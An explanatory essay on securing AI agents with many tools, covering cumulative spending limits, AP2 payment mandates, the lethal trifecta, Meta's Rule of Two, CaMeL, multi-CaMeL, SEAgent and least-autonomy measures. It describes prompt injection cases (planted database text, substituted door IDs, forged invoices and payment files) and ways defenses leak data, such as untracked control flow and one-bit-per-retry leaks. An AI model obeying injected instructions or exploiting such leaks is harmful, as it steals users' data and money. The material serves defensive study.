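Reviewing each tool separately doesn't catch this. If the office gives the agent 15 tools, it can approve them in 15 separate reviews. But information can flow from any tool to any other, which makes 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, and there are 2,730 ordered chains of three different tools. Adding a sixteenth tool requires only one more review but creates 30 more pairs.

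### Many small payments

A single permission can also become unsafe when an agent uses it repeatedly. If the office allows orders of up to $200 each and sets no overall limit, an agent can spend $60,000 in 300 orders, and every order would pass a check on its own. Leaks add up in the same way. The amount of one order, in whole cents up to $200, can carry about 14 bits, so 300 orders can carry nearly 4,300 bits, enough for a paragraph of somebody's email.

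| Kind of limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | $200 per order | Any number of $200 orders |
| Cumulative | $500 per week | $26,000 a year on things nobody needed |
| Purpose-bound | Two boxes of paper for Dana, once, for under $60 | The wrong paper, and the office needs a new grant for every purchase |

A cumulative limit works only if all spending counts toward the same total. If two suppliers' websites each enforce their own $500 limit, the agent can spend $1,000.

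Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worry that impact penalties could allow many AIs, each with a low impact, to have a large impact together. They deliberately use this effect in their asteroid design.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets shops and payment companies check an agent's spending authority for themselves. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and it is now at version 0.2. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed record, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. According to UCP, a related standard for shopping through agents, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

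Under AP2, a user who is present approves the finished cart, while a user who will be away signs open mandates, which set conditions such as buying a certain pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The agent must first repeat back its interpretation of what to buy. When it finds a purchase that meets the conditions, it closes the mandates for that purchase. AP2 requires that merchants and payment companies always receive the closed versions. According to the payments vendor Eco, the conditions in an open payment mandate can include a budget, permitted payees, ranges of amounts and dates, and rules on repetition.

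The signatures prove that the user granted the authority, and they tie each payment to one checkout. An agent with a mandate for paper can't use it to pay for gift cards, and both sides have evidence if there is a dispute. But a mandate enforces only the conditions in it. If the manager signs one for office supplies at up to $200 per order, with no total budget and no limit on the number of orders, the agent can still place 300 orders, now with valid signatures. The agent also chooses among the purchases that meet the conditions, so a planted product review could lead it to a bad one. A merchant can ask the user to come back and confirm a vague request, but doesn't have to.

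### Two rules of thumb

Since nobody can review thousands of chains by hand, some practitioners label tools by a few properties and forbid certain combinations. The software developer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), names three properties that an agent should never have together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Labeling 15 tools for these three properties takes 45 yes-or-no answers, while checking every ordered pair of tools takes 210 reviews.

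A single tool can have all three properties. An add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish what it had read in a proposed code change. Besides email, external communication includes loading an image or giving the user a link to click, since both can carry data out. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such problems quickly by blocking the route data takes out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

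The trifecta is about stolen data. It doesn't cover an agent that deletes files or wastes money on a stranger's instructions, because neither requires sending private data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens external communication to include changing anything, and private data to include sensitive systems. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties without supervision:

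- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

The purchasing agent has all three. The office could remove A by letting the agent read only mail from staff, or restrict C by having the manager approve each order and message. Removing B would leave the agent with no account to order from. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web freely, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

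Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its answers, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without thinking. This last problem is serious, because few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. The rule also applies per session, so an agent with A and C could save a stranger's instruction in a file, and an agent with B and C could obey it in a later session, unless the office treats the file as untrustworthy.

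### CaMeL: controlling what flows between tools

Both rules limit which tools an agent can have at the same time, but the purchasing agent's job needs the whole combination. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), lets the agent keep its tools and controls what passes between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

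1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. **Separated data.** A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The privileged model never sees either one.
3. **Tags on values.** A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Because the email is untrusted, so is the address taken from it.
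4. **Policy check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's rule. The program may always fetch the email, but it may send a message only to a trusted address. For any other address, the user has to approve.

Separating the plan from the data prevents the email from adding steps to the plan. It doesn't stop hidden text from making the quarantined model return an attacker's address, so CaMeL also needs the tags and the policy check.

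The protection is only as good as the policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message substituted another ID, so the agent gave the attacker access even though it followed the correct plan. A rule that accepted only known IDs would have prevented this, but it would also have refused the daughter if her ID was new.

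*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, later ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off. Turning the checks on prevented this, but CaMeL then completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them.

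One of the successful attacks got around even the separation of plan and data. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, which let whoever wrote the file choose what the agent did.

Garby and colleagues also describe two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In the first, a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the flag as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email because the flag is "yes", which reveals that the balance is high. The second leak comes from a loop that reruns failed programs. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. One bit is seldom serious,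 but without a limit on attempts, 54 attempts could reveal a 16-digit card number.

Their own agent, Randori, runs in a programming language whose tracking has computer-checked proofs of correctness. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It gets more done partly because a plan can endorse an untrusted value, which exempts the value from the check. The plan must make the endorsement before the agent reads any untrusted data. The proofs don't make an endorsed value safe. Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to verify plans.

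### Protected agents that are unsafe together

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can each have this protection and still be unsafe as a group. The researchers built a system in which a main agent gives work to a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

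The database agent and the main agent treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. The main agent then sent its summary in a message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the main agent as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is nearly unavoidable. If a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents are flexible enough to pass results from one tool to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions but can't see the data, and the interpreter rejects instructions that depend on a tool's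 output.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
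| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In every agent, the attacks that got past CaMeL worked like the one on the notification agent. No defense here helped the newest models much, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model.

### Rules about paths

In a mandatory access control system, a central policy sets where information may flow, and individual programs can't override it. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system of this kind for agents. Each tool gets five labels, including how sensitive its actions are, whether its output is trustworthy and whether its output is personal. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to which others. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths.

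One rule forbids any path from highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email. Such a path is the danger in letting the purchasing agent both read and send mail. Another rule forbids any path from unchecked external content to a tool that makes a significant change. A path can pass through any number of steps and agents, so Ji and colleagues needed only four rules for their tests. To account for information that an agent remembers between requests, SEAgent clears the agent's context after each request, and when it brings an old item back, it restores the item's history in the graph.

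SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14 percent to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with other benchmarks, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show how many ordinary tasks it would have blocked there. On API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks, average accuracy fell from 72.97 to 68.29 percent with the memory system on. Accuracy on tasks that needed exactly two tools fell from 74.39 to 50.00 percent. In a multi-agent test, SEAgent did about as well as an unprotected system, but the researchers had turned off the rules.

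Ji and colleagues counted false alarms in one version of API-Bank and found only two. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could use the exception. The purchasing agent would trigger false alarms constantly, because the rules forbid paths like reading a stranger's email and then placing an order. SEAgent also allows any path that no rule mentions, so a mislabeled tool could go unnoticed.

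### Counting what an agent can influence

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes checking combinations of permissions before any agent runs. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do, plus everything the agents it can influence may do. One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads or the two can exchange messages. Like Miller's estimate *TA*, this measure assumes the worst about every agent along the way.

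To keep the result manageable, Parisel counts only influence that reaches far enough across the organization. He arranges its resources in a tree, much like an organization chart, and defines the distance between two different resources as

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and *F* is between 1 and 2 depending on how sensitive they are. With *F* at 1.75, two resources in the same small finance team (*D* = 3) are 0.014 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource that share only a top-level division (*D* = 1) are 0.219 apart.

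A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, someone has approved every significant link between agents, and no combination of agents can defeat a control. For example, an agent that requests access shouldn't be able to influence the agent that approves the request.

Parisel applies this to ten invented agents with a maximum span of 0.5, and two of them exceed it. Parisel also flags two pairs in which each agent is well within the limit. In one of these pairs, one agent writes the evidence that the other reads before deciding on the first agent's request. The office would have the same problem if the purchasing agent wrote the justifications for its orders and a second agent relied on them to approve the orders.

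The example shows that the method can find conflicts that a review of single permissions would miss, but it doesn't measure how many harmless pairs the method would flag in a real company. The distance also doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, so Parisel leaves that difference to other checks.

### The cost in failed tasks

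CaMeL's policies and its planning in advance each cause it to fail some tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any policies, so their results show the effect of planning alone. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. Often an agent learned only from a tool's output that it needed an extra step, but its plan didn't allow for one. In other cases, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the main agent continued without noticing.

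More capable models plan better. With Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, using CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by an average of 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by only another 0.85 points.

The policy checks further reduce the number of tasks completed, and a better model may not help, because some tasks can't be done without a forbidden flow. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL with policies completed 7.

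Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how much damage an attack would do. As a rough estimate, suppose that attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeed 1.5 percent of the time and that CaMeL lowers task completion by 13.4 points, although these figures come from different benchmarks. If one task in a hundred contains an attack, then over 100,000 tasks CaMeL prevents 15 successful attacks and causes 13,400 tasks to fail. It is worth using only if a successful attack does about 900 times as much damage as a failed task. An unwanted box of paper does far less damage than that, but a stolen customer database could do enough. A more skillful attacker would succeed more often, which would make CaMeL worthwhile at a lower level of damage.

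### When every flow is permitted

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user had asked for this flow of information from the file to the payment. Randori blocked the attack when Garby and colleagues removed its ability to endorse data, but then it couldn't make a legitimate payment from a file either. CaMeL's designers found the same case in their own tests and consider it outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

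The false invoice from the landlord gets through the same way. The agent is allowed to read the invoice and tell the manager about it, and the manager is allowed to pay it. The manager's approval satisfies the Rule of Two, and the manager would willingly sign a payment mandate. An impact penalty that exempts the agent's messages would not count the resulting payment either.

Tags could still help if the manager saw them. A system like CaMeL already records that the account number came from an email, so it could show that source next to the number, along with a warning that the office has never paid that account. The manager could then call the landlord on the phone number in the lease, which the sender of the email had no chance to change.
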